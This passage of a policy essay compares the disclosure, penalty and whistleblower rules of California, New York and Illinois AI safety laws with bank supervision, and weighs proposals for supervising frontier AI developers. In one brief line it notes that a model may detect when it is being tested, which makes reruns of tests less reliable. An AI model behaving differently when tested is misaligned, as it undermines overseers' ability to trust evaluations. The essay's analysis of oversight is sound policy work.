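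California weakened its penalty while making the filings more secret. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The good-faith exception makes sense when experts disagree about the risks. But the penalty for lying should probably go up when outsiders can no longer catch a lie.

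Employees may make lying riskier than fines do. A former executive exposed Ranbaxy's fraud, and California and Illinois protect employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger. In Illinois, they can report to the emergency agency, the attorney general or a federal authority. California's list of permitted recipients omits the agency that receives the filings, so an employee who knows a confidential summary is false would have to tell somebody who may never have read it. California's amendments also removed protection for contractors. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own.

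### A bank supervisor without its usual powers

The RAISE Act places New York's AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, and makes the office report to the department's superintendent. But the office will not supervise AI developers the way the department supervises banks.

The New York State Senate's *Examinations; right of inspection; penalties for refusing to permit examination* (section 36 of the state's Banking Law) lets the superintendent examine a bank whenever it seems necessary and normally requires an examination every year. A bank that refuses must pay a penalty for each day it does so. The RAISE Act does not give the AI office a similar right to enter a developer's premises or read its files.

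Section 36 also protects banks from outsiders better than the RAISE Act protects AI developers. Under Section 36, examination reports and related correspondence, including the bank's own copies, are confidential and "shall not be subject to subpoena", though the superintendent can publish them if that would serve the public. The RAISE Act exempts AI filings only from public-records requests.

The bank secrecy rule does not appear to cover AI filings. It applies to companies that the department supervises under the Banking Law, and the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law. The department has used the rule to protect other kinds of company, such as student loan servicers, and any report they give the department is confidential in the same way under *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 3 § 409.12*. But the Banking Law names student loan servicers and not AI developers. The AI office probably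 couldn't create the same protection by rule, so developers would need the legislature to act.

Developers may not want the full confidentiality that applies in bank supervision. Justia's *Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* sets out the department's rule that a regulated company may not reveal such information without permission, but AI developers remain free to publish what they file. If the office started to rate developers, that freedom would bring back the unraveling that Prescott described for banks.

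The superintendent may have some power to investigate developers under more general laws. Section 306 of the Financial Services Law, published by the New York State Senate as *Attendance of witnesses; production of documents and records*, lets the superintendent subpoena documents and witnesses for hearings and investigations. *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 301*, on Public.Law, also gives the superintendent the powers conferred by "any other law of this state". The RAISE Act requires a hearing before the office can fine a developer for a false or missing registration, so a subpoena seems possible there. It is much less clear whether the office could use a subpoena to check an incident report, because only the attorney general can sue over those reports.

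### Who checks the regulator?

Each state agency must produce an annual report with anonymized totals of the incidents it has reviewed. The totals won't show what the agency did about any incident or how long it took. The agencies could send full incident reports to legislators, but none of the three laws requires them to. An agency that failed to act on a serious warning would therefore be hard to catch, unless a public disaster followed.

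In Illinois, two separate offices receive every incident report, so one can notice if the other does nothing. This safeguard may be more useful than the annual totals.

New York and Illinois also charge developers for the cost of running the system, as bank supervisors and the FDA charge their industries. Developers can't refuse to pay, but there are so few of them that one company might be paying a fifth of an office's budget. That is a reason to want to see how the office treats that company, though it isn't evidence of capture.

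### The case for supervising developers like banks

Wills argues that governments should combine wide powers to gather information with discretion over how to use it. Under this scheme, the law would require developers to accept supervision before training models above some computing threshold. Supervisors would start with regular reports from developers, and could then ask for internal documents, interview staff and sit in on meetings. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a license.

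The main argument for supervision is that nobody yet knows which detailed rules to write. Supervisors could learn how developers work before imposing many requirements, and could give informal advice about a small problem instead of suing. They would also see how developers use unreleased models internally. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that supervision is justified only if no other kind of regulation would work, supervision could work, and the goal matters enough to outweigh the risks of giving officials discretion. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

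Dedicated continuous supervision, a more intensive version, would assign a permanent team to each developer. Its supporters argue that companies learn to game predictable reports, and that the worst dangers may arise between releases, when developers use new models in their own research. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size for five AI developers would require 75 to 100 people.

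This kind of supervision would encourage candor far more than today's state laws do, because a company is less likely to hide a test result that a supervisor could find in its files next week. But developers would also have more to fear from admitting problems to a supervisor who could stop a release. They currently risk little by being frank with California's emergency office, which doesn't have that power.

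Wills is open about the danger of capture, especially where companies can pay much more than the government. The proposed remedies include:

- moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years
- making them wait several years before taking a job with a company they supervised
- examining the same issue at several companies at once
- dividing the work among agencies, so that a company would have to capture more than one
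- having other organizations review the supervisors' work.

These seem sensible, but they operate mostly out of public view. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had information and discretion, and they still moved slowly. Wills's proposal would be stronger if it included a rule about what supervisors must eventually publish.

### Where AI developers differ from banks

The oldest reason for bank secrecy, that a bank can fail because people hear it is weak, doesn't apply to AI. A model doesn't become more dangerous when people hear that it failed a test. There are exceptions, such as a report that explains how to get past a safeguard, but a regulator can redact the method and publish the failure. Customers and investors might leave a developer after bad news, but that is more like what happens to a drug company than a bank run.

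The lack of runs and bank failures in AI also has a drawback. A bank's hidden losses usually come out eventually, and investigators can then ask what the supervisor knew, but an AI model that came close to causing a disaster may leave no visible trace. The public would therefore have fewer chances to judge an AI regulator by its results, and more reason to want to see its decisions.

Because there are only a few frontier developers, governments can study each one closely, but anonymity is nearly impossible. If California reports three incidents in a year, journalists will guess whose they were, and the agency may respond by removing any useful detail. Researchers will also struggle to learn what works, because five companies are too few to repeat the study of enforcement orders, which compared large numbers of banks before and after the law changed.

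Governments have many people who can read a loan file but few who can judge whether a test of a model's honesty was sound. By Berlin's reasoning, that makes candor harder to obtain. But AI evidence can be unusually easy to check. Inspecting the reactor lid at Davis-Besse required going inside, whereas an official with access could search a developer's logs or rerun a test on the same model. Reruns are less reliable when a model can detect a test.

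There is no accepted measure of how dangerous a model is. Bank supervisors argue about capital ratios, but they know how to calculate one. Without such a number, a developer can defend almost any reassuring summary as a reasonable opinion, and a regulator can defend almost any delay. Wills's supporters take this as a reason to give officials discretion. It is at least as good a reason to ask for test records instead of summaries, since records leave less room for a developer's judgment about what counts as risky. Even accepted measures don't settle everything, since Silicon Valley Bank improved its measured risk by changing an assumption.

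### Ways to get candor without lasting secrecy

The easiest improvement would be to adopt the rest of the NRC's system, in which companies file both a complete and a redacted version. The three states let developers redact their public safety documents and make them describe what they removed and why. But the developer keeps the full version for five years and has no duty under these laws to send it to the state. If developers had to file both versions, an official could see whether a redaction protected a trade secret or only the company's reputation. This wouldn't help much with facts missing from the full version.

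Outside reviewers with full access could also find problems without publishing everything, as METR's reviews of Anthropic have shown. Illinois's audits will be compulsory, unlike METR's reviews, but the auditors will mainly check whether developers followed their own frameworks, whereas METR assessed whether the models were dangerous. A better law would require auditors to assess the danger too, let the state choose the auditor, and give the state the unredacted report.

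Delayed release is harder to design. The OCC has proposed opening most bank records after 25 years, and the FDA publishes much of its review once it approves a drug. Twenty-five years would be far too long for an AI model that its developer may retire within two. Many security reasons for secrecy would expire with the model, although an attack that worked on it might still work on its successor. Lawsuits are the bigger obstacle, because a developer that fears them won't feel much safer if its report becomes public while people can still sue over the incident. A delay of perhaps five years, with an exception for methods that remain dangerous, might be a reasonable start, but nobody has evidence about the right length.

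Publishing enforcement decisions has the best record of the five designs, since it made bank regulators act faster after 1989, but it would do little under current state AI laws. The main penalties already require a lawsuit, which is normally public, and the agencies have no power to issue safety orders, so they have none to publish. Outsiders can't see when an agency decides to do nothing, so a state could require its agency to report how many incidents it investigated, how many it referred to the attorney general and how long each step took. These figures wouldn't reveal a developer's secrets, though with so few developers they might reveal who had an incident.

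The states could also offer limited immunity, as the FAA did for pilots and the EPA did for companies that reported their own violations. The immunity would have to match what these laws punish. A developer breaks SB 53 by hiding an incident, making a false statement or failing to follow its own framework, but not merely because its model causes an incident. So a state could promise to waive most of the fine for failing to follow a framework if the developer reported the breach promptly, before anybody else found it, and then fixed it. The state should keep the full fine for lying, and raise it well above $1 million. The promise would also have to bind the attorney general, who brings the lawsuits. Even then, the developer could still face claims from the FTC, other states and private plaintiffs over the same facts.
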